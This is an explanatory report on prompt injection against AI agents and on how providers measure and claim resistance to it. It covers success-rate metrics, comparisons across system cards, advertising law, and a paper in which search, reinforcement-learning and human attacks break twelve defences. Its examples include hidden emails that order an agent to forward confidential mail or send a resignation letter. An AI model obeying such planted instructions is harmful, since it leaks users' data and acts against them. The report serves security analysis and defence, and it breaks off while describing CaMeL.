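# What AI model providers can truthfully claim about resistance to prompt injection

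## How prompt injection works and how resistance to it is reported

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or the business that operates the software. The problem has grown with the spread of agents, in which a model uses tools to read email, browse websites, edit files or send messages on a person's behalf. An agent has to process material written by strangers and can act on it. The companies that train the most capable models now test how often such attacks succeed and publish the results as percentages.

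In September 2022, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He used it for a trick that Riley Goodside had just shown, in which a line of input overrode the instructions in a translation prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the software will later retrieve, without using the software directly.

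### An attack on an inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread messages in an inbox, and one of them looks like an enquiry from a vendor. Below the visible text, the sender has added instructions, in white letters on a white background, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address and then carry on with the task. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, describes a very similar attack in a post about its browser extension.

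The attacker needs only an email address and a paragraph of English to attempt this attack. When the agent calls its email tool, the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools, prompts and permissions, fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input after the user's request. This text includes the attacker's paragraph, which is hidden from a person by its white lettering. If the attack fails, the model simply writes the summary. If it succeeds, the model first issues a search for "confidential" and then a command to send the results to the outside address. The harness executes both because the user gave the agent permission to search and to send. The model then writes the summary, and the user who reads it has no particular reason to check the sent folder.

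The planted instruction need not resemble the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against the agent in its Atlas browser. An email planted in the user's inbox directed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. In a post on designing agents to resist injection, OpenAI reports that the attacks it most often sees against ChatGPT are attempts to pass secret information from a conversation to a third party. It adds that most of those it knows of fail because the agent refuses.

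The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the inbox attack works only if the agent has access to private data, takes in content from unvetted people, and can communicate with the outside. For example, an agent that can send mail only to approved recipients cannot forward the confidential messages to a stranger, even if the model follows every instruction in the hidden paragraph.

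Most of these conditions are outside the control of the provider, the company that trained the model. The provider can train the model to be less ready to follow planted instructions, and it publishes a system card, a report released with each model on its tests and safeguards. The deployer, the organisation that builds or runs an agent on a provider's model, decides which mailboxes the agent may open and whether it may write to strangers. Either of them can add safeguards, meaning protections outside the model's trained behaviour, such as a probe that inspects tool results and flags content that looks like an injected instruction. Sometimes one company fills both roles, as OpenAI does with Atlas. Very often the roles are separate, and the provider that measured the model's resistance and the deployer that set the agent's permissions have never seen each other's work.

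### Why a model can follow the wrong person

In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant only for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this for good with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never treats the data as a command. In his 2022 post, Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for the material to work on. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

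Prompt injection is hard for a model to resist because of the form of its input, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The stream contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, the fetched emails and the model's own reasoning. Special markers divide it into roles, and each role is supposed to carry a certain authority. The model should use text in the tool role, where the emails arrive, as information and never follow it as instructions. Providers train models to respect this ranking, known as an instruction hierarchy, but no separate mechanism enforces it. Ye and colleagues argue that models in fact infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, so a sentence on a web page written like a user's request gains some of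 a user's authority.

*ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to model architecture, traces part of the weakness to an earlier stage. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A standard model embeds instructions and data in the same way, so nothing at that stage distinguishes "forward these messages" as a user's order from the same words quoted in an email.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because a model only ever predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of security flaw in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Other parts of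 the system can still offer firm guarantees. For example, a harness that blocks mail to unknown addresses will block it even when an injection has succeeded against the model. The model's own resistance is a tendency, stronger in some models than in others, and the way to measure it is to attack the model many times and count how often the attacks succeed.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

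In a direct injection, the attacker types into the conversation to try to override higher-ranking instructions. Willison's post describes an early example, in which a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. People discovered that they could tell the bot to ignore its instructions and say something else, and one of them got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The attackers were the bot's own users, and they embarrassed the startup that ran it.

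In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and instead places instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool result. The hidden paragraph in the inbox is one example. Another, from David C, is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Each route by which outside content reaches the model is a content channel, and attackers reach different channels in different ways. Greshake and colleagues distinguish text that an attacker leaves on a public page for a search to retrieve from text that the attacker sends to the target, as with email. They also describe a case between direct and indirect injection, in which the victim copies a snippet containing hidden instructions from the attacker's website and pastes it into the chat.

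Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though Willison (2024) complains that people keep confusing the terms. By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection exploits an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. The easiest way to tell them apart is by the user's role. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon is the attacker, whereas the user in the inbox attack is the victim. The planted request may look harmless because people forward emails all day, so a model that refuses every dangerous question could still forward the mail.

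Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap somewhat. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a direct injection when the user's message imitates the operator's instructions to borrow their authority. Indirect injection, the subject of most published figures for agents, has no such overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 separately tests whether the model refuses malicious requests from its user and whether planted instructions can hijack it. The part on injection takes up about seven of the card's more than 190 pages.

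### Three rates from one test

A typical test consists of scenarios, each specifying a task for the agent, the tools it may use, and the attacker's goal, such as obtaining a copy of a private file. The attacker makes repeated attempts in each scenario, and a person or an automated system judges whether each attempt succeeded. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program does this. A provider can report three quite different figures from the same attempts.

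The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. The scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Success within *k* attempts is the probability that an attacker given *k* tries succeeds at least once.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A provider tests a model with 20 attempts in each of 10 scenarios, 200 in all. Six attempts succeed in the inbox scenario, one succeeds in each of four other scenarios, and none succeeds in the remaining five, for a total of 10 successes.

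| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10 successes ÷ 200 attempts | 5% |
| Success within 10 attempts | average over the 10 scenarios | 30% |
| Scenario rate | 5 scenarios with a success ÷ 10 scenarios | 50% |

The middle figure, 30%, is the average over all ten scenarios of the chance that 10 attempts, drawn at random from a scenario's 20 recorded attempts, include at least one success. For a scenario with *c* successes and a draw of *k* attempts, that chance is 1 − C(20 − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(20, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With *k* = 10, it is exactly 50% for a scenario with one success, 99.5% for the inbox scenario, and zero for a scenario with no successes. Averaged over the ten scenarios, the same formula gives the attack success rate of 5% when *k* = 1 and the scenario rate of 50% when *k* = 20. The two outer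 figures are therefore the ends of one curve, which rises with the number of attempts the attacker makes.

A reader cannot work out the other figures from the 5% alone. The attack success rate would be 5% whether all ten successes fell in the inbox scenario or one fell in each scenario, but the scenario rate would be 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success within ten attempts would be 40%. The true figure in the example is 30% because the successes cluster. Where they cluster matters a good deal to a company whose product is an inbox assistant.

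An attack success rate needs a definition of which runs count as attacks. If an agent never opens the poisoned page, counting that run as a resisted attack makes the model look stronger than it is. In the post on its browser extension, Anthropic counts only the attacks that the model encountered. For the later system card, it selected browser environments in which the agent always views the attack.

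### What the attacker in the test can do

The same model can also score very differently against different attackers. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but Anthropic warns in the system card that a fixed collection can give a false sense of security. Ye and colleagues explain that a model may resist an attack because it treats text from a tool as having no authority to give commands, or merely because it was trained on that pattern of attack. Only the first protects it against an attack in unfamiliar words, and a test made up of familiar attacks can't distinguish the two.

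An adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to how the target behaves. It may be a person, or another model that proposes an injection, observes the result and revises. A transferred attack, which someone develops against one model and then tries on another, falls between fixed and adaptive attacks. The arithmetic above treats the 20 attempts in a scenario as interchangeable, but an adaptive attacker will tend to do better on the twentieth attempt than on the first, and an average over all of them hides that difference.

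These details matter to more than specialists because the figures are used outside system cards. A deployer who wants to offer an inbox agent to customers may need a safety case (also called a safety argument), which is a structured argument, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The provider's percentage is an obvious piece of evidence to include, and it may be the only measurement a small deployer has.

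Suppose the invented test appeared in a system card. "In this test, 5% of attempts succeeded" would be true no matter who repeated it. "The model resists 95% of prompt injections" omits the test and makes a claim about all prompt injections, which nobody has counted. A deployer who writes "there is a 5% risk that an attacker gets into our agent" is applying the same figure to a different harness, attacker and number of tries. The question is which statements about such figures are true, and whether those that are true for the provider who ran the test are also true for a deployer who did not.

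## The view that a measured rate with stated conditions is an honest claim

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that 3.70% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each, extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before acting) and no safeguards running. A reader can accept this result without believing that the model is secure. On this view the conditions are part of the claim, and a provider is honest if it states them beside the rate and has not arranged the test to flatter its model.

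After Anthropic released its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat pointed out that for years nobody had put a number on the risk of prompt injection. Security teams could warn that an agent might follow planted instructions, but that warning applied to every agent, so it didn't help anyone choose between two of them. The Opus 4.6 card reported separate rates for different channels. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical desktop with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Deployers can use these rates when deciding whether an agent needs a desktop or could do the same job through code.

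### Comparing models over time

Rates become more useful when a provider repeats a test on each new model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* takes its browser figures from Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Two months later, the rate in the Opus 5 card was 3.70%. The two cards appear to use the same test, since both use 129 environments and give 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

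The same two cards also show a regression. In May the lowest rate in the table was 5.9%, for Mythos Preview. In July its successor, Mythos 5, had a rate of 29.7%. Anthropic printed that figure but compared it only with newer models, so a reader needs the May card to notice the change. Anthropic could fairly reply that no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 when auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, was on. But the regression still matters to anyone who deploys Mythos 5 without auto mode. They would also be wrong to assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack, since Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had a rate of 0.93%.

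A provider that has measured a regression can act on it. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later OpenAI card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, the networking company, wants a rule for such cases. Providers would publish rates for every release and hold back for further safety review any model that worsens by more than three percentage points on the most successful attack techniques. Cisco typed its own attacks into conversations, so its figures concern direct injection and jailbreaking. A similar rule for planted web content would have held Mythos 5 for review, because its rate was almost 24 points higher than Mythos Preview's.

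Rates can be compared over time only if they come from the same test. Anthropic retired one external benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and the scores no longer distinguished between them. That is a good reason, but it means new models can't be compared with old ones on that benchmark. Anthropic partly made up for this by running older models on the replacement, an indirect injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On that benchmark, the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

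A comparison in words is worth much less than a measured rate. OpenAI summarises GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". That sentence would be true whether the attack success rate fell from 4% to 3% or to 0.4%, and nobody could use it to check the next model.

### Why a permissive test should give a cautious figure

Anthropic says its adaptive tests reflect a "deliberately permissive threat model", in which the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they do not know how the target has set up its agent and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. The sender of the poisoned vendor email, for instance, has never seen the agent's tools or standing instructions, and a recipient may well notice repeated versions of the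 message. If the test conditions do favour the attacker more than real conditions, the published attack success rate should be higher than the real one.

The column without safeguards is the other source of caution. Suppose an attack succeeds against the bare model at a rate *r*, and the product's safeguards stop a share *b* of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The rate in the product is then *r* × (1 − *b*), which cannot exceed *r* because *b* cannot be negative. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 with thinking, *r* was 0.56% and the rate with probes was 0.18%, so the probes stopped about two thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. An attacker who learned to evade the probes completely would only raise the rate back to 0.56%.

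One apparent exception is Anthropic's computer-use test without thinking, where the attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic turned the probes on. The rise comes from one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic reasonably attributes to noise.

The bare rate also has the advantage of staying the same when only the safeguards change. Anthropic's browser rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% in May with safeguards and thinking, and 0.08% in July with auto mode. The bare rate was 31.5% both times. A provider can change its safeguards without releasing a new model, so a reader who has only the protected rate cannot tell which part of the system improved.

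The argument holds only if the product has safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Cowork always runs with probes, so the bound holds for its customers. If a deployer connects the same model to a harness with no probes, *b* = 0 and the bare rate becomes an estimate with no safety margin. This will often be the case with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, quoted in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, makes the related point that a third party hosting such a model itself needs to know how the model behaves by default. The bound also doesn't cover tasks, tools or content that the test left out, where *r* itself could be higher.

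Some outside evidence suggests that the tests overstate how often attacks succeed. In a 2026 post, Willison describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email agent running on Opus 4.6. Nobody had managed it after 6,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and equally good, the true rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, far below the 17.8% that Anthropic had measured for the same model on a desktop. But the challenge used email rather than a graphical interface, and the agent's instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email. These differences are large enough that the result supports the direction of Anthropic's argument but is little help in estimating the size of the overstatement. Willison took the result as a sign that the labs' training is making attacks much harder, but he still would not recommend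 a production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

Anthropic's point about repeated attempts is weaker for attacks planted on public web pages. In the same part of the card, Anthropic notes that a single payload on such a page can compromise any agent that processes it. The attacker makes one attempt at each of many targets, so no target sees a suspicious series. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate carried over to a page that 100,000 agents read, about 200 of them would follow the attacker's instructions. The permissive test probably overstates the risk of an attack on one person's inbox, but it may not overstate the risk of mass planting.

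### What each provider discloses

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 states more conditions than the other disclosures compared here. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, covered in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The jump between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is enough reason not to apply the Opus 5 rates to these newer models.

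OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, had one section on prompt injection, with one score, 0.963. VentureBeat observed that the test covered only connectors (links to outside services) and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. For GPT-6 Sol, which followed in October, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. Cross takes the indirect figure from the CellCog blog's analysis of OpenAI's card, so it is third-hand and should be checked against the card before anyone relies on it.

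The table's figures for Google, Meta and xAI come from other organisations. Gray Swan tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic published a result for Meta's Muse Spark alongside its own, and Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. "Unstated" means that press accounts quoting the figure leave out that condition, though the tester's own documents may include it.

| Model and tester | Kind of attack | Channels | Safeguards | Attempts allowed | Metric | Headline figure |
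|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | Indirect, adaptive | Browser (coding and computer use tested separately) | Off, then on | 10 per scenario | Attack success rate | 3.70% off, 0% on |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI | Indirect, known attacks | Connectors | Unstated | Unstated | Robustness score | 0.963 |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI | Direct | Conversation | Unstated | Unstated | Robustness score | 99.99% |
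| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI | Indirect | Retrieved documents, emails, web content | Unstated | Unstated | Robustness score | 97.13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan | Indirect | Unstated | Unstated | 15 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
| Muse Spark, printed by Anthropic | Indirect, transferred | Coding, computer use, other tools | Whatever Meta runs on its public endpoint | 15 | Success within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
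| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, Cisco | Direct, over several turns | Conversation | Base model only | Unstated | Attack success rate | 88.3% |

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the models, because the other columns show that the tests differed. If GPT-5.5's score is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded, which is also the rate for Opus 5 in a browser without safeguards. A buyer who saw only those two numbers would think the models were equally resistant. OpenAI got its figure by replaying known attacks through connectors. Anthropic got its figure from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, in environments chosen so that the model always encountered the attack.

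Each disclosure also lacks something a deployer would want. Anthropic's pages on injection cover only instructions hidden in tool results, so they give no rate for direct injection. They also omit the share of harmless content that the probes flag by mistake, and error margins, although several of the differences between models are small. GPT-5.5's score doesn't cover attackers who adapt or any channel except connectors. The most important omission from the GPT-6 Sol figures is the number of attempts, because a score of 97.13% would mean very different levels of resistance depending on whether the attacker had one try at each target or fifteen.

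Gray Swan and Cisco can attack a model from outside, but they cannot switch a provider's own protections off and on. Google, Meta and xAI would have to publish results with and without those protections themselves. The Grok figure also depends heavily on reasoning mode, which the deployer controls. Turning it on reduced the rate Cisco measured from 88.3% to 43.5%.

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, covers prompt injection in a separate section of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). Under third-party assurance, the report lists four Gray Swan exercises, including a public bug bounty on indirect injection and a test of reward hacking (scoring well without really doing the task). Many readers will read only the abstract, which gives no injection rate. It does say that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure covers dangerous requests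 from the model's own user, not planted instructions.

### Robustness of 97% and a success rate of 3%

A robustness score of 97% and an attack success rate of 3% can describe the same result, and both are accurate. Readers draw different conclusions from them because people judge a percentage by its distance from the nearer end of the scale. They see 97% as an excellent mark with a little room for improvement, and 3% as a count of successful attacks.

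The difference matters most when someone compares two scores. Cross correctly describes the gap between GPT-6 Sol's direct and indirect results as 2.86 points. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. GPT-6 Luna, a sister model, scored 95.80% on indirect injection, only 1.33 points below Sol, but its failure rate of 4.20% is almost 50% higher than Sol's. If these rates carried over, a deployer could expect about 29 successful attacks against Sol and 42 against Luna for every 1,000 planted instructions.

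Even a single account may report some results as the model's success rate and others as its failure rate. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 97% accuracy on several indirect benchmarks and failed on 0.05% of the direct attacks made by OpenAI's automated attacker. Both results look good because the less favourable one is given as a success rate and the more favourable one as a failure rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the average success rate of indirect attacks on the same model at 3.77%. A reader who compares this with the 0.05% for direct attacks can see that the danger lies mainly in outside content.

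Robustness scores also don't show how much persistence helps an attacker. At a score of 97.13%, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% on one attempt to 20.0% within 15. That is below the 38% or so that independence would predict, but still much higher than most readers would expect from "97% robust".

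Attack success rates can also mislead, because readers may mistake a low rate for zero. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* avoids this mistake by describing a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. A provider that wants readers to understand its figure would do best to publish the success rate with the number of attempts and leave out the robustness score.

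### What the law asks of a performance claim

US law also sets a standard for honest performance claims. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and the Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the company says that tests prove the claim, it must have test results that do so.

In 2025 the Commission applied this to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission's complaint, the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively, and independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, little better than chance. The order, which the Commission finalised that August, forbids Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.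 Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations, and the order binds no other company, but the case shows how the Commission evaluates a percentage claim.

A vendor quoting injection figures could easily repeat the fault alleged against Workado, whose customers used its tool on one kind of text when the model had been built for another. An example would be advertising an email agent as "99.99% resistant to prompt injection" based on GPT-6 Sol's score against direct attacks. That number might be accurate for commands typed into a chat, but the buyer's risk comes from commands in emails. By contrast, OpenAI's test alone would be enough to support the claim "97.13% of indirect attacks failed in OpenAI's test", assuming the second-hand figure is right.

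A rate of zero needs the same care. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, and The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But if attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing none break in a fair sample of 129 would still be (1 − 0.023)^129, or about 5%. The test therefore leaves room for roughly one breakable scenario in 43, even if the sample is fair. The headline was The Decoder's, not Anthropic's, but a deployer who copied it into an advertisement would be making the claim in its own name and would need evidence for it.

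Stated conditions protect a provider only where readers will see them. The Commission has long held that fine print cannot correct a misleading headline. A system card that prints "without safeguards" and "with auto mode" at the top of adjacent columns easily meets that standard. A sales page that quotes the 0% figure and links to the card probably does not. The law does not require an outside tester, and a provider's own experiments can count as evidence if qualified people ran them objectively.

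### Whether disclosure penalises those who disclose

Critics of this view can point to what happened to Anthropic in May. It published attack success rates for browser use for several models, with and without safeguards, and VentureBeat put one of them, 31.5%, in a headline about a hijacked agent. OpenAI had published only a single score for resisting known attacks, where higher is better, and the same article could criticise it only for measuring too little. If customers react to headlines, a provider does best by testing fewer channels against weaker attackers, and providers that publish honest rates lose business to those that make vague claims.

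Two months after the hijacking headline, however, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem, based on the same browser test. Opus 5's improvement was impressive largely because Anthropic had already published the bad figure for Opus 4.8. Both headlines left out conditions stated in the cards, which hurt Anthropic in the first case and helped it in the second.

Economists have a more general reply. If buyers assume that a silent provider is about average, any provider that knows it is better gains by publishing. The average of those who stay silent then gets worse, and buyers lower their opinion of silent providers. That gives the next-best provider a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The reasoning is sound, but it requires buyers to notice missing figures and be able to compare published ones. Injection rates don't meet the second condition.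 GPT-5.5's 0.963 was published, but a buyer would have had to read the card closely to see that it came from an easier test than Anthropic's 31.5%.

The law does little to correct this, because the Commission's test applies to claims that a company makes. A provider must be able to support every rate it publishes, so one that publishes none usually has nothing to substantiate. Cisco's proposal that every provider publish rates for every release would remove the advantage of publishing nothing, but it is only a recommendation. Large customers could achieve much the same by refusing to buy a model for agent work until its provider supplies, for the channels they intend to use, a success rate, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards.

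## The view that no measured rate supports a claim of security

A customer who knows the success rate, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards still has only a record of past attacks. On a stricter view, no such record supports the claim that an agent is secure, however low the rate, because an attacker chooses the next attack and will choose one that works. Someone who holds this view can accept that 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test and still deny that the figure is an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve next month.

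### Why a frequency is not a guarantee

A failure rate is a good forecast when future cases resemble the tested ones. If one brake in a thousand fails on the test bench, about one in a thousand will fail on the road, because nothing on the road selects for faulty brakes. But attackers select for failures by trying different inputs until one works and then reusing it.

Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that an injected text *x* takes over an agent. A test that replays a collection of attacks estimates the average of *s*(*x*) over that collection. A claim that the agent is secure to within some small ε means *s*(*x*) ≤ ε for every *x* that an attacker with stated resources could find. The average can be close to zero while the maximum is 1. Suppose an agent ignores 999 of 1,000 test injections and always obeys the last one. Its attack success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that injection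 will succeed every time, against every user of the agent.

An adaptive test comes closer to the maximum because the attacker searches for texts with a high *s*(*x*). But the result is only the highest value that one attacker found with one budget, and a longer search could find a higher one. Error margins don't help much because they account for chance in drawing a sample, and attackers don't choose their emails at random.

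Cryptographers face the same kind of opponent, and they define security as holding against every attacker with a given amount of computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) want defences for language models to meet a similar standard. They argue that a test can never prove a defence robust, only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Cryptographers can base a security claim on a mathematical problem that people have failed to solve for decades, but nobody has shown that finding a successful prompt injection is hard in that way.

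### Twelve defences under attack

The main evidence for this view comes from the same paper, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences, each with the methods they thought most likely to break it. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

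Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds a prompt optimised automatically to resist jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, though Circuit Breakers mainly targets jailbreaks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.

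Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the same tool calls appear again, the content probably caused them, rather than the user's request.

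The attacks belong to four families, all of which generate candidate texts, score them and use the best to generate more. Gradient methods use the model's internal values to choose which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable for text and used them only on RPO. In reinforcement learning attacks, an attacker model practises against the defended system and is rewarded for getting closer to success. Search attacks use one language model to rewrite the most promising candidates and another to grade them. In the last family, people devise the attacks.

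Seven of the defences can run on top of different models, and the search attack gave the following results for two of them. The scenarios come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent uses tools for simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
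|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns support this view better than the headline result does. The fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so a provider that ran only this test could truthfully have reported an attack success rate of zero. The search then succeeded in 47% to 81% of the scenarios.

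The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised it to 96%. Against RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%. The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack's success rate rose from 76% with no description of how MELON works to 95% with a full one.

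Nasr and colleagues call the results of the search attack success rates, but in this report's terms they are scenario rates, because a scenario counts as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeds. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the 75% for GPT-5 Mini with the 3.70% for Opus 5. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 on a desktop, 78.6% by the 200th attempt, is a closer comparison.

The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The most successful person to attempt all 29 had a 75% success rate.

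Most submissions failed, however. With Spotlighting in place, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and fewer than 1% against GPT-5 Mini. A provider could truthfully report the second result as "over 99% robust", and a critic could just as truthfully report the same contest as a 100% defeat. The critic's figure is better for judging a claim of security, because an attacker needs only one text that works and can copy it from whoever finds it.

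### What the NCSC and OpenAI concede

Two statements from December 2025 support this view from outside academic research. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. He advises organisations to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. He also warns buyers about any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

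Two weeks later, in a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. It added that the nature of the problem makes deterministic security guarantees challenging. This admission carries some weight because a provider has commercial reasons to say the opposite.

Both statements are expert judgements, not proofs, and they lead to different advice. OpenAI wants to make exploitation harder by continuing to find attacks before outsiders do. David C would rather limit what the model can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then no longer forward the user's mail.

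### What a provider could claim instead

People who reject measured rates as evidence of security can still accept claims about how a system works. The most closely studied example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 suggestion that one model should plan and act while another reads untrusted content.

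In CaMeL, the planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which an ordinary software interpreter runs. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.

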